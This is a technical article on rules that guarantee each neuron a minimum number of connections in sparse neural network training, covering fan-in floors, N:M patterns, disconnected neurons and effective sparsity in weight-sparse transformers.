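# Guaranteed minimum connectivity per neuron in sparse training: fan-in floors and N:M patterns

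## How neurons lose all their connections in sparse networks

Guaranteed minimum connectivity is a family of rules for training sparse neural networks, in which most connections between neurons have a strength of exactly zero. Without such a rule, training can set all of a neuron's connections to zero, and the neuron then plays no part in the computation. The rules prevent this by setting a minimum number of connections that each neuron keeps. Engineers adopted some of them mainly for speed, because computer hardware can process regular patterns of zeros faster than scattered ones. Others are meant to keep useless neurons from accumulating in the network.

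### Weight matrices, budgets and masks

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, write the linear part of a layer as y = Wx + b, where x holds the inputs, W the weights and b the biases. Each row of the matrix W holds the weights entering one neuron, and each column holds the weights leaving one input. A zero in W is a missing connection.

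A neuron's fan-in is the number of nonzero weights in its row of the layer's weight matrix. Its fan-out is the number of nonzero weights in its column of the next layer's matrix. A neuron can therefore have many inputs but no outputs.

The density of a matrix is the fraction of its entries that are nonzero, and its sparsity is one minus the density. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million entries, so at a density of 1/1000, about 4,200 of them may be nonzero. This limit is the matrix's L0 budget, named after the L0 norm, which counts nonzero entries. A mask is the pattern of zeros and ones that sets which entries may be nonzero.

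Top-k masking is a common way to choose the mask. After each training step, it keeps the k largest weights of the matrix by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. For example, with a budget of k = 5, a layer with three neurons and four inputs keeps five of its 12 weights.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Neuron B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
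| Neuron C | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.5 |

The five largest magnitudes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Three of them are in A's row and two in C's, so B has a fan-in of zero even though 42% of the matrix survives. Input 3 also loses its whole column. The procedure only compares B's 0.3 with the weights of other neurons and doesn't measure whether it was useful.

B is now a disconnected neuron, one with no nonzero weight entering it or none leaving it. A neuron with no inputs produces the same number for every input to the network, so a bias in the next layer could replace it. A neuron with no outputs affects nothing. *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond* (2020) explains that the remaining connections of such a neuron are useless too, and that deleting them can disconnect its neighbours in turn. Every nonzero weight attached to a disconnected neuron wastes part of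 the budget.

A neuron can also be dead with all its weights in place. The popular activation function ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, so a neuron whose sum is negative on every input contributes nothing.

### Sparse models that people train in order to read them

Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, whose entries are residual channels. Each layer reads from this list and adds its results back to it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with attention layers. An MLP layer contains ordinary neurons, each of which reads from some residual channels and writes to others. An attention layer moves information between tokens using vectors called queries, keys and values. Each coordinate of these vectors is an attention channel, which has incoming weights just as a neuron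 does.

In a dense transformer, where nearly all weights are nonzero, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform many functions at once, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The company's researchers hypothesised that a model with few connections per neuron would be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, applying top-k masking separately to each weight matrix after every step. They started from dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, until the sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. The parts responsible for simple behaviours were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token).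 However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of comparable ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still lists this compute requirement as a drawback, along with the difficulty of keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The "parts responsible" are circuits, which Gao and colleagues define as sets of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to a residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They find a circuit by deleting nodes from the trained model until only the smallest set that still performs the task remains. Their circuit for closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

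### What chance alone does

A random mask gives a baseline for how many neurons should lose all their connections at such densities. Each entry of the matrix is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others. In *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2022) call a network with such a mask an Erdős–Rényi network, after the two mathematicians who studied random graphs of this kind.

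Most of the transformers that Gao and colleagues trained have 2,048 residual channels, so an MLP neuron has 2,048 possible inputs. At p = 1/1000 its average fan-in is 2,048 × 0.001, or about 2.05. The chance that all 2,048 entries are zero at once is

0.999^2048 ≈ 0.129.

About 12.9% of neurons have no input, 26% have exactly one, 27% have two, 18% have three, and about 15% have four or more. Each neuron also writes to the same 2,048 channels. If the outgoing connections are equally sparse and independent of the incoming ones, the chance that a neuron has at least one of each is 0.871 × 0.871, or about 0.76. The other 24% or so have no connections on at least one side, so in a layer of 8,000 neurons, roughly 1,900 do nothing useful.

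A random mask with average fan-in m leaves roughly a fraction e^(−m) of neurons without inputs. This is 37% for m = 1, under 2% for m = 4, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 for m = 10. Density by itself matters little. A matrix at 1% density with 2,048 inputs has an average fan-in of about 20, so practically every neuron has at least one input.

Gao and colleagues found that widening a weight-sparse transformer while holding its L0 budget fixed improves both its capability and its interpretability, but they note that the wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron. Doubling the width halves the average fan-in, in this example from 2.05 to 1.02. By the formula, the share of neurons with no input under a random mask would then rise from 13% to about 36%.

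In a plain layered network the losses also accumulate from layer to layer, because a connection from an empty neuron carries no information. Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, worked this out. If r neurons in one layer have a path back to the input, the expected number in the next layer that have one is

|V| × (1 − (1 − p)^r),

where |V| is the number of neurons in that next layer. Put in 2,048 neurons per layer and p = 1/1000, and the share cut off from the input is 12.9% in the first layer, 16.8% in the second and 18.2% in the third, levelling off near 19%. A neuron also needs a path forward to the output. The share of neurons with both is approximately the product of the two separate shares, so connectivity falls off sharply once either direction thins out. For the networks that Pasande and colleagues simulated, with more of the density given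 to the smaller matrices, the drop came at about 99.6–99.7% sparsity. When every matrix had the same density, connectivity began to fail earlier and declined more gradually.

A transformer tolerates disconnected neurons better because its residual stream carries information past any layer whose neurons have lost their connections. Pasande and colleagues leave networks of this type to future work. However, the 24% figure refers to individual neurons, and a residual stream does not reconnect them.

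### Why magnitude can make it worse

Top-k masking, unlike random masking, doesn't affect all neurons equally, because the weights of one neuron tend to be large or small together. In training, each weight moves according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. The gradient is the value of the weight's input multiplied by a factor shared by all of the neuron's incoming weights. If that factor is small, all of those weights get small gradients. AdamW, the optimiser that Gao and colleagues use, evens out much of this difference by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. But they add a constant of 0.1 to the divisor, so weights whose gradients are well below 0.1 still move slowly, and AdamW also shrinks all weights a little at every step. A neuron's whole row of weights can therefore fall below the cutoff together, as B's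 did in the example.

Most of the evidence that neurons lose all their connections comes from other kinds of network. *DARB* (2019), a study of pruning (removing weights from a network), found that the share of weights kept varied widely between rows of the same layer when nothing constrained the pattern. Once pruning reached 95% or more, many rows lost all their weights and performance dropped sharply.

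Gao and colleagues describe RigL, a standard method of dynamic sparse training, as similar to their own method. RigL starts sparse, and at intervals it removes the smallest weights in each layer and adds connections where the gradient is largest. Lasby, Golubeva and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity*, found that above 90% sparsity RigL removes all incoming weights from large numbers of neurons. Tomczak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks*, found that in networks with 784 inputs at 98% sparsity, the standard deviation of fan-in settled at about 5.5 times the mean, compared with about 0.25 for a random mask of the same size and density. At a ratio of 5.5, a few neurons have hundreds of connections and a great many have almost none. Some of this unevenness may come from the way RigL adds connections rather than from the removal of small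 weights, so this ratio doesn't carry over directly to top-k masking.

Magnitude pruning does not always empty rows, either. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layer by layer and by magnitude. Each neuron kept incoming connections roughly in proportion to the density of its layer. Outgoing connections were spread unevenly, at least in networks trained with Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. They thought this unsurprising, since pixels near the edge of a digit image carry very little information. An estimate for weight-sparse transformers based on fan-in alone could therefore miss much of the problem.

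Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons in their models but don't give a count or say how many have no connections. To reduce the number of dead neurons, they keep at least four nonzero values in every neuron and attention channel when masking.

### The price of a guarantee

In the small matrix above, a rule that guarantees every neuron at least one input would have to keep B's 0.3 and, with the budget still at five, remove C's −0.5. The following sections examine how much a guaranteed minimum increases the loss and whether it puts meaningless edges into the circuits that researchers extract.

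It is still unclear whether empty neurons are a fault. Lasby and colleagues think that RigL maintains its accuracy at high sparsity by emptying neurons, which leaves a narrower layer whose remaining neurons have enough inputs to compute something. Pasande and colleagues, however, found that in their networks at 99.9% sparsity, ordinary dynamic training left only 48% of connections on a complete path from input to output. Steering removals and additions toward complete paths raised that above 98%, and the share of images whose true class was among the network's top five guesses rose from 21% to 35% on a 100-class benchmark. *TRIM* (2025) reports that when language models were pruned after training, ranking weights by magnitude across a whole layer gave a perplexity of 59.86, against 23.48 when ranking them separately within each neuron's row (lower perplexity means better text prediction).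 That result favours treating neurons equally, but these models had no chance to adapt to their masks.

A worse loss is a particular problem for someone who trains sparse models in order to interpret them. These models already need hundreds of times the usual compute, and the obvious way to recover the lost performance is a larger L0 budget, which leaves more connections to interpret.

Meaningless edges would more directly threaten the goal of making the model interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, observe that the zeros in a sparse model need no explanation, since they contribute nothing, and that the open question is whether the surviving weights can be understood. With a guaranteed minimum, some of those weights may be there only because the rule required them, not because they are useful. Gao and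 colleagues use the number of edges in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine edges, so a single spurious one would be more than a tenth of what a researcher has to explain.

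## Floors, equal counts and N:M patterns defined

Each rule that guarantees connections is a condition on the mask of a weight matrix. In a mask with n rows and d columns, each row sum is a neuron's fan-in, each column sum is the number of connections from one input, and the sum of all entries is the budget, k.

### The rules as sums

| Rule | Condition on the mask | Nonzero weights needed |
|---|---|---|
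| Fan-in floor | Every row sums to at least j | At least jn |
| Fan-out floor | Every column sums to at least j | At least jd |
| Constant fan-in | Every row sums to exactly f | fn |
| Exact N:M | Every group of M consecutive entries in a row sums to exactly N | ndN/M |
| Transposable N:M | In every M × M block, each row and each column sums to exactly N | ndN/M |

A floor is only a lower limit, so one neuron can have hundreds of connections while another has j. Constant fan-in gives every neuron the same number. An exact N:M pattern also restricts where in the row the connections can lie. *CAST* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training language models with 2:4 patterns, defines an N:M pattern by dividing each row of d entries into d/M groups of neighbouring entries. With eight inputs and a 2:4 pattern, a neuron keeps two of inputs 1 to 4 and two of inputs 5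 to 8.

Reordering the columns of a matrix, together with the rows of the previous layer that feed them, doesn't change what the network computes, so which inputs are neighbours is arbitrary. The order does affect which weights compete within each N:M group, though it doesn't affect a floor or a constant fan-in. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021), NVIDIA's description of its hardware for 2:4 patterns, gives an example with a random matrix. Reordering the columns before pruning raised the total magnitude of the surviving weights from 83.7 to 102.9.

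Hubara, Chmiel and colleagues introduced the transposable version in *Accelerated Sparse Neural Training* (2021). A layer multiplies its inputs by W, but to pass the error back to earlier layers, training multiplies by the transpose of W, in which columns become rows. A pattern that holds only along the rows of W therefore speeds up the forward multiplication but not the backward one. *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training* (2021) calls the row-only version 2:4 1D and the transposable version 2:4 2D.

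A budget of nonzero weights can be too small to meet a floor. The 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at a density of 1/1000 has about 4,194 nonzero weights for 2,048 neurons, so the highest fan-in floor it can meet is two. A floor of four would need 8,192, almost twice the budget. Gao and colleagues use a minimum of four, and their sparsest models have about this density. In describing the rule, they don't specify whether they count the weights entering a neuron or those leaving it, or which takes priority when the minimum and the budget conflict.

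### Which rules imply which

The rules on rows form a chain, from the strictest to the loosest:

transposable N:M ⇒ exact N:M ⇒ constant fan-in of dN/M ⇒ fan-in floor of dN/M

The middle step holds because each row has d/M groups with N nonzeros in each. With 2,048 inputs and a 2:4 pattern, every neuron has exactly 1,024 connections. A neuron that meets one floor also meets every lower floor.

Equal counts do not guarantee an N:M pattern. The row 1111 0000 has a fan-in of four but breaks the 2:4 pattern, because its first group has four nonzeros and its second has none. A floor does not guarantee equal counts either, since four rows with sums of 6, 4, 3 and 3 all satisfy a floor of three.

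Some of the rules coincide at the extremes, though. Lasby and colleagues treat constant fan-in as an N:M pattern in which the group is the whole row, with M = d and N = f. A floor becomes constant fan-in when the budget is exactly jn, because every row then gets its minimum and nothing is left over. N:M patterns also nest. For example, every exact 1:2 mask is also an exact 2:4 mask, and every exact 2:4 mask is also an exact 4:8 mask.

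Exact 2:4 sparsity along rows does not guarantee that every column has a nonzero. Suppose a mask has four rows, each 1100 1100. It satisfies exact 2:4 and gives each neuron four connections, but columns 3, 4, 7 and 8 are empty, so those inputs have no connection into the layer. Changing the last two rows to 0011 0011 makes the mask transposable, with two nonzeros in every column.

Empty columns are a practical risk only at low density. In a random exact 2:4 mask with n rows, a given column is empty with probability (1/2)^n, which is 1 in 16 for four rows and effectively zero for 2,048. In a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with a constant fan-in of two, the probability is (1 − 2/2,048)^2,048, or about 13.5%. At this density, a mask that gives every neuron the same number of inputs can still leave as many columns empty as a random mask without that constraint.

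Keeping a neuron connected on both sides requires a fan-in floor on its incoming weight matrix and a fan-out floor on its outgoing weight matrix. Each side needs its own floor because methods for removing neurons differ in which side they zero. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) compares methods that zero a neuron's incoming row, methods that zero both the incoming row and the outgoing column, and its own method, which zeroes the outgoing column.

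### Choosing which weights to keep

Each rule allows many masks, and the usual aim is to pick the one that keeps the most total magnitude. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use the term "comparison group" for a set of weights that are compared with one another to decide which to keep. In ordinary top-k masking, the comparison group is the whole matrix. For constant fan-in, it is a row, and the algorithm keeps the f largest weights in each. For exact N:M, it is a group of M neighbouring weights, of which the algorithm keeps the N largest. For 2:4, Mishra and colleagues remove the two smallest weights in every four.

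A floor combines two comparison groups. The algorithm has two steps:

1. In every row, reserve the j largest weights. This uses jn places.
2. Pool the weights that remain in all the rows, and fill the other k − jn places with the largest of them.

No mask that obeys the floor keeps more total magnitude than this one. For any number of weights kept in a row, keeping the largest ones preserves the most magnitude. The floor requires at least j weights per row, so these include the reserved ones. There is therefore a best mask that contains every reserved weight. The other places are unrestricted, so it is best to fill them with the largest remaining weights.

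The three-neuron matrix from the previous section is small enough to check this in full. In descending order, the magnitudes are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 for neuron A; 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for B; and 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 for C. With a budget of five and a floor of one, the algorithm reserves 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, then adds 0.7 and 0.6. The total is 3.3, compared with 3.5 without a floor. There are 792 ways to place five nonzeros in this matrix, and 624 of them leave no row empty. The table sorts these 624 into six groups by how many nonzeros each neuron gets, and gives the best total in each group.

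| Places for A, B, C | Largest total magnitude |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 3.3 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 3.2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2.9 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2.7 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 2.6 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 2.4 |

A cruder version runs top-k first and then restores weights to any row below the floor. It gives the same guarantee but exceeds the budget, keeping six weights instead of five in this case. Gao and colleagues compare models of different widths with exactly the same number of nonzero weights, which suggests that they count the protected weights within the budget.

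A fan-out floor works the same way, with columns in place of rows. Imposing both floors at once is harder, because a single weight can satisfy both a row and a column. In the small matrix, reserving the largest weight in every row and every column fills all five places: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, B's 0.3 and the 0.2 that joins B to input 3, for a total of 2.8. But the 0.2 already gives B a connection, so the 0.3 isn't needed. Replacing it with A's 0.7 raises the total to 3.2. No mask that meets both floors can have a higher total, because it must include a weight from the third column, where the largest is 0.2, and the four largest weights elsewhere add up to 3.0.

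Transposable patterns raise the same difficulty in every block. Hubara and colleagues choose which weights to remove by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard type of optimisation that routes units through a network at the lowest total cost. Each row of the block sends out as many units as it needs zeros, each column takes in as many as it needs, and the cost of sending a unit from a row to a column is the magnitude of the weight where they cross. The lowest-cost flow identifies the weights to remove. A 4 × 4 block has only 90 transposable 2:4 masks, so Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, use the simpler method of trying all 90 and keeping the best.

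An exact flow calculation is slow if the mask changes during training. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it added 70% to the training time for a 4:8 pattern, even though Hubara and colleagues updated the mask only once every 40 steps. They also offer a greedy method, which added 14%. It goes through the weights of a block from smallest to largest magnitude and removes each one whose row or column still has too few zeros. The total magnitude it removes is at most twice the minimum possible.

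This shortcut weakens the guarantee because it removes a weight if either its row or its column still needs zeros. Every row and column gets enough zeros, but some can get too many. In the worst case that Hubara and colleagues construct, the method removes seven weights from a 4 × 4 block where four would be enough. Suppose that the pattern is 2:4 and the four smallest weights of a block are all in one row. The method reaches them first and removes all four, because every column still needs zeros. A neuron whose weights are all small, like B, could lose its connections in one block after another, which an exact pattern should prevent.

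*TSENOR* (Meng, Makni and Mazumder, 2025) builds the mask from the other direction, as the last stage of a faster approximate solver. It adds weights in order of preference as long as the row and the column both have room. This can leave gaps too. In the paper's example of a transposable 2:4 block, the fourth row and the fourth column each end up with one nonzero instead of two, and the entry where they cross is already nonzero. A swap fixes this by removing the weight at row 2, column 2, and adding those at row 2, column 4 and at row 4, column 2. Both gaps close, and the total magnitude rises by 0.32. *TSENOR* makes such a swap only when it increases the total, so the procedure alone doesn't guarantee that every gap closes.

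### How many masks each rule allows

The number of masks that remain under a rule is one measure of how strict the rule is. A 4 × 8 matrix with 16 nonzeros, half of its entries, gives these counts:

| Rule | Number of masks | Share of all masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 601,080,390 | 100% |
| Fan-in floor of 1 | 598,138,512 | 99.5% |
| Fan-in floor of 2 | 556,346,000 | 92.6% |
| Fan-in floor of 3 | 346,792,208 | 57.7% |
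| Constant fan-in of 4 | 24,010,000 | 4.0% |
| Exact 2:4 | 1,679,616 | 0.28% |
| Transposable 2:4 | 8,100 | 0.0013% |

With no restrictions, the number of possible masks is the number of ways to choose 16 places out of 32. With a constant fan-in of four, each row has 70 possible patterns, so four rows give 70^4 masks. Under exact 2:4, each of the eight groups has six patterns, which gives 6^8. The two transposable blocks have 90 patterns each, which gives 90^2. Floors exclude few masks until they come close to the average fan-in, which is four here. Going from a floor of three to exactly four per row cuts the number of masks by a factor of 14.

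Hubara and colleagues call this count "mask diversity" and propose using it to rank rules by how much they are likely to reduce accuracy. For an 8 × 8 matrix at 50% density, they report 1.8 × 10^18 unrestricted masks, 5.7 × 10^14 for 4:8 and 2.8 × 10^12 for 2:4. *Bi-directional Masks for Efficient N:M Sparse Training* (2023) later used the measure to argue that transposable patterns restrict a network too much, and proposed separate masks for the forward and backward passes, which gives up the guarantee on columns.

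Hubara and colleagues' formula for counting transposable masks is correct when each row has a single zero, but with two zeros per row it gives 144 masks for a 4 × 4 block, and the true number is 90. The error is greater for larger blocks. They recommend transposable 4:8 partly because its diversity, 1.7 × 10^13 by their formula, is similar to that of ordinary 2:4. The exact count is about 1.2 × 10^11, which is 24 times lower than for ordinary 2:4 rather than six times higher. The correction reverses the ranking of these two patterns by diversity but doesn't affect the accuracy measurements.

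Mask diversity is also a poor measure of how often a rule will interfere with training, because it weights every mask equally. The floor of one excludes only 0.5% of the masks in the table, but those are the masks with an empty row, which magnitude masking tends to produce.

At the densities of weight-sparse transformers, even a floor of one nonzero per row rules out practically every mask. In a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with 4,096 nonzeros, an average of two per row, the chance that a random mask leaves no row empty is below 1 in 10^150.

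Such ratios exaggerate the loss of freedom, however. Gao and colleagues measure the freedom in choosing a mask by the number of bits needed to specify it, which is the logarithm of the number of possible masks. An unrestricted mask for this matrix takes about 46,900 bits. A floor of one removes the least, about 500 bits or 1%, while a constant fan-in of two removes about 3,900 and an exact 1:1024 pattern about 5,900.

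### Cases that are easy to misclassify

The best-known N:M rule, NVIDIA's 2:4, doesn't guarantee any connections. Mishra and colleagues state it as at least two zeros in every group of four, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) does the same. *Enabling Unstructured Sparse Acceleration on Structured Sparse Accelerators* (2024) gives the general version, at most N nonzeros in each block of M. Because the rule sets only a maximum, a row of zeros satisfies it, and a 2:4 matrix can contain any number of disconnected neurons.

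Other researchers, including Huang and colleagues and Lasby and colleagues, require exactly N nonzeros per group, and Tasou and colleagues describe the hardware format as exactly two. In most work the difference has no effect, because the standard procedure removes the two smallest weights in each group and keeps the other two. Removing a third would save neither memory nor time, because the hardware stores two values per group even if one is zero. The convention of keeping two creates the floor, since the chip would accept fewer nonzeros.

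The ceiling and the exact pattern coincide when the matrix is as full as the ceiling allows. A 4 × 8 matrix has eight groups of four, so with at most two nonzeros in each, it can reach 16 only if every group has two. At lower densities, a mask can satisfy the ceiling without matching the exact pattern. At a density of 1/1000, a group of four has 0.004 nonzeros on average, and nearly every mask already satisfies the 2:4 ceiling. Gao and colleagues, who tried 2:4 sparsity to speed up their computations, also define it as a minimum of two zeros per group. In a matrix that sparse, meeting this requirement would not guarantee any neuron a connection.

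The same applies to the other formats that NVIDIA's hardware supports. *RT-Lynx* (2026) lists 1:2, 2:4 and 4:8, each for particular number formats, whereas Lasby and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only 2:4 had hardware support. All three patterns have a density of 50%, far higher than that of transformers trained to be interpretable.

Hubara and colleagues use N for the number of zeros, so their 3:4 pattern is what most others call 1:4. The guarantee an N:M pattern gives depends on the direction of its groups. *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training* notes that groups run along one dimension of the matrix for the forward pass and along the other for the backward pass. Exact groups that run down the columns guarantee fan-out but can leave a row empty.

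Constant fan-in often appears under another name. Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, prunes a language model after training. It scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input, measured over sample text. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each neuron's row, taking the same fraction from every row, so the scores affect which connections survive but not how many each neuron keeps. At 50% sparsity, every neuron in a layer with 4,096 inputs keeps 2,048 of them. Sun and colleagues call this pruning "per output" and list the results as unstructured sparsity, though they acknowledge that the pattern is stricter than usual.

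Constant fan-in can also arise by accident. To save time when finding the k largest weights of a big matrix, approximate methods divide the weights into buckets and choose some from each. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the buckets lined up with the rows of the matrix, which imposed an unintended structure and made training somewhat worse. If every bucket is one row and supplies the same number of weights, the matrix has constant fan-in.

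Some methods described as constant fan-in allow empty rows. Lasby and colleagues think that emptying neurons helps at high sparsity, so their method, SRigL, removes a neuron when too few of its weights rank among the most important in the layer, usually fewer than 30% of its fan-in. It then gives the freed connections to the remaining neurons, which raises their common fan-in. Each row of the final mask sums to either zero or the new fan-in, so the surviving neurons have equal counts but the layer no longer has a floor.

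Gao and colleagues use the term "sparsity floor" differently, for a lower limit on a penalty in the loss. In an appendix, they tested an alternative to top-k masking that penalizes the model according to its estimated number of nonzero weights. When the penalty was strong, the model often switched off all of its weights and stopped learning. They prevented this by clipping the penalty at a fixed minimum, after which removing more weights no longer reduces it. Because this limit applies to the network as a whole, a model can stay above it with all of its nonzero weights in a few neurons and none in the rest.

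## What a minimum count guarantees, and whether a disconnected neuron can recover

A floor, a constant fan-in and an exact N:M pattern all constrain the number of nonzero weights, but whether those weights do anything depends on the rest of the network. The case for such rules also rests on the assumption that a neuron can't easily regain lost connections. *Cannistraci-Hebb Training on Ultra-Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) openly makes this assumption, since its method permanently deletes every neuron that lacks incoming links, outgoing links or both. Whether the assumption holds depends on which links are missing and how the training procedure treats zeros.

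### Connected, reachable and active

A neuron is connected if it has at least one nonzero incoming weight and at least one nonzero outgoing weight. It is reachable if a path of nonzero weights runs from the network's input through the neuron to the network's output. It is active if it affects the network's output for at least one input.

The following network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each, one output and no biases. Every hidden neuron and the output have exactly two incoming weights, so the network has a constant fan-in of two and therefore satisfies a fan-in floor of two.

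| Neuron | Reads from | Feeds | Connected | Reachable | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both inputs | D, E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Both inputs | D, E, F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Both inputs | F | Yes | No | No |
| D | A and B, with positive weights | Output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | A and B, with negative weights | Output | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | B and C | Nothing | No | No | No |

F has no outgoing weight. C has weights on both sides, but its only outgoing weight leads to F. E lies on a complete path, but A and B never output a negative number, so E's sum is never positive and its ReLU always gives zero. Only seven of the network's 14 weights affect its output.

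Pasande and colleagues distinguish forward reachability, a path from the input to the neuron, from backward reachability, a path from the neuron to the output. A fan-in floor guarantees only the first. In a plain layered network where every weight matrix has a fan-in floor of one, each neuron in the first hidden layer has a connection from an input, each neuron in the second layer has a connection from a neuron in the first, and so on, so every neuron is forward reachable. By the same argument in reverse, a fan-out floor of one in every matrix makes every neuron backward reachable. Together, the two floors make every neuron reachable. In the example, a fan-out floor would give F a connection to the output, which would make both F and C reachable.

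No rule about counts can guarantee that a neuron is active, since E is inactive despite having weights on both sides. Neurons also become inactive in networks that don't restrict their weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes language models trained with a penalty on the neurons' outputs. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of neurons output nothing throughout a training step of about a million tokens.

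### Layer collapse and effective sparsity

The most obvious failure of reachability is the loss of an entire layer. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, call it layer collapse when an algorithm removes every weight in one layer while it could still remove weights from others, leaving the network unable to learn. They studied methods that prune a network before training by ranking all its weights in a single list.

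Several of these methods score a weight by multiplying it by a gradient. Tanaka and colleagues proved that, in a simple fully connected network without biases, these scores add up to the same total in every layer. If that total is 1, the average score is 0.001 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.00001 in a layer of 100,000, so a single cutoff for the whole network removes nearly everything from the larger layer first. Random pruning instead empties the layer with the fewest weights, and magnitude pruning of an untrained network empties the widest layers, because standard initialisation gives them the smallest weights.

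Scoring the weights repeatedly solves the problem, because the average score in a layer rises as the layer loses weights. SynFlow, the method Tanaka and colleagues propose, removes weights over 100 rounds. It scores each weight by the total strength of the paths through it, where a path's strength is the product of the weight magnitudes along it. A weight on no complete path scores zero, so SynFlow removes it in the next round.

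The difference is large at extreme compression ratios (the original number of weights divided by the number left). *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) reports that VGG-16, an image classifier, could still learn something after SynFlow compressed it by a factor of 100,000. Two earlier methods, SNIP and GraSP, failed at factors of 100 and 1,000 respectively.

Avoiding layer collapse is a weak requirement, though. A single weight per layer is enough, even if those weights don't form a path. Any fan-in floor meets the requirement, and so does Gao and colleagues' procedure, which keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix.

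Vysogorets and Kempe define direct sparsity as the fraction of weights that an algorithm has removed. Their effective sparsity also counts inactive weights, which remain after pruning but no longer matter. In their example, pruning 11 of 21 connections leaves ten, an apparent compression of 2.1 times. Five of those ten lead to or from neurons that are cut off, so the effective compression is 4.2 times.

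In real networks the gap can be much wider. Vysogorets and Kempe randomly pruned 99% of the weights of LeNet-300-100, a small digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs. The effective compression was about 1,000 times instead of the nominal 100. The formulas of Pasande and colleagues for random masks give almost the same figure and show where the weights are wasted.

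| Matrix | All weights | Surviving at 1% density | Expected on a complete path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs to 300 neurons | 235,200 | 2,352 | 216 |
| 300 neurons to 100 neurons | 30,000 | 300 | 29 |
| 100 neurons to 10 outputs | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Total | 266,200 | 2,662 | About 254 |

The bottleneck is the last matrix, whose ten surviving weights can connect at most ten of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer to the output. Anything that feeds only the other 90 is useless. A fan-in floor would barely help, because about 95 of those 100 neurons already have a path from the input, but most have no outgoing weights. A fan-out floor of one would require 100 weights in the last matrix, which has only ten.

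SynFlow shows almost no gap between direct and effective compression, since it removes useless weights as they appear. Vysogorets and Kempe found that this accounts for much of its reputation. On LeNet-300-100, it clearly beats SNIP and GraSP at equal direct compression but falls behind both at equal effective compression. Similarly, if a floor improves a network at a fixed budget, part of the gain may come from making otherwise useless weights contribute to the output. That gain is real if the budget counts every nonzero weight, but it matters less to someone who can delete the useless weights after training without losing accuracy.

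Effective sparsity doesn't count every useless weight. Vysogorets and Kempe define a weight as inactive if the output never depends on it, but they only check whether it lies on a complete path. E's three weights in the small network do, so they count as active even though the output never depends on them. The check can also count a weight as inactive when it affects the output. A neuron with no inputs but a nonzero bias emits a constant, so its outgoing weight shifts the output even though no path from the input runs through it.

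### What residual connections change

A transformer that lost every weight in one MLP layer would work like a transformer without that layer, because the residual stream bypasses each layer. But individual weights can still be disconnected. Vysogorets and Kempe found that magnitude pruning after training soon disconnected most of the networks they tested, while ResNet-50, which has residual connections, stayed connected at higher compression. Yet when ResNet-50's direct sparsity was just above 99%, only about one in 100 of its surviving weights was still on a complete path from input to output, which made its effective density about 100 times lower than its nominal density.

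Residual connections also change which paths a floor can guarantee. Gao and colleagues describe a minimum for neurons and attention channels but don't mention the residual channels that join them. A neuron can therefore meet a floor on both its incoming and outgoing weights while reading from a channel that nothing has written to, or writing to a channel that nothing later reads.

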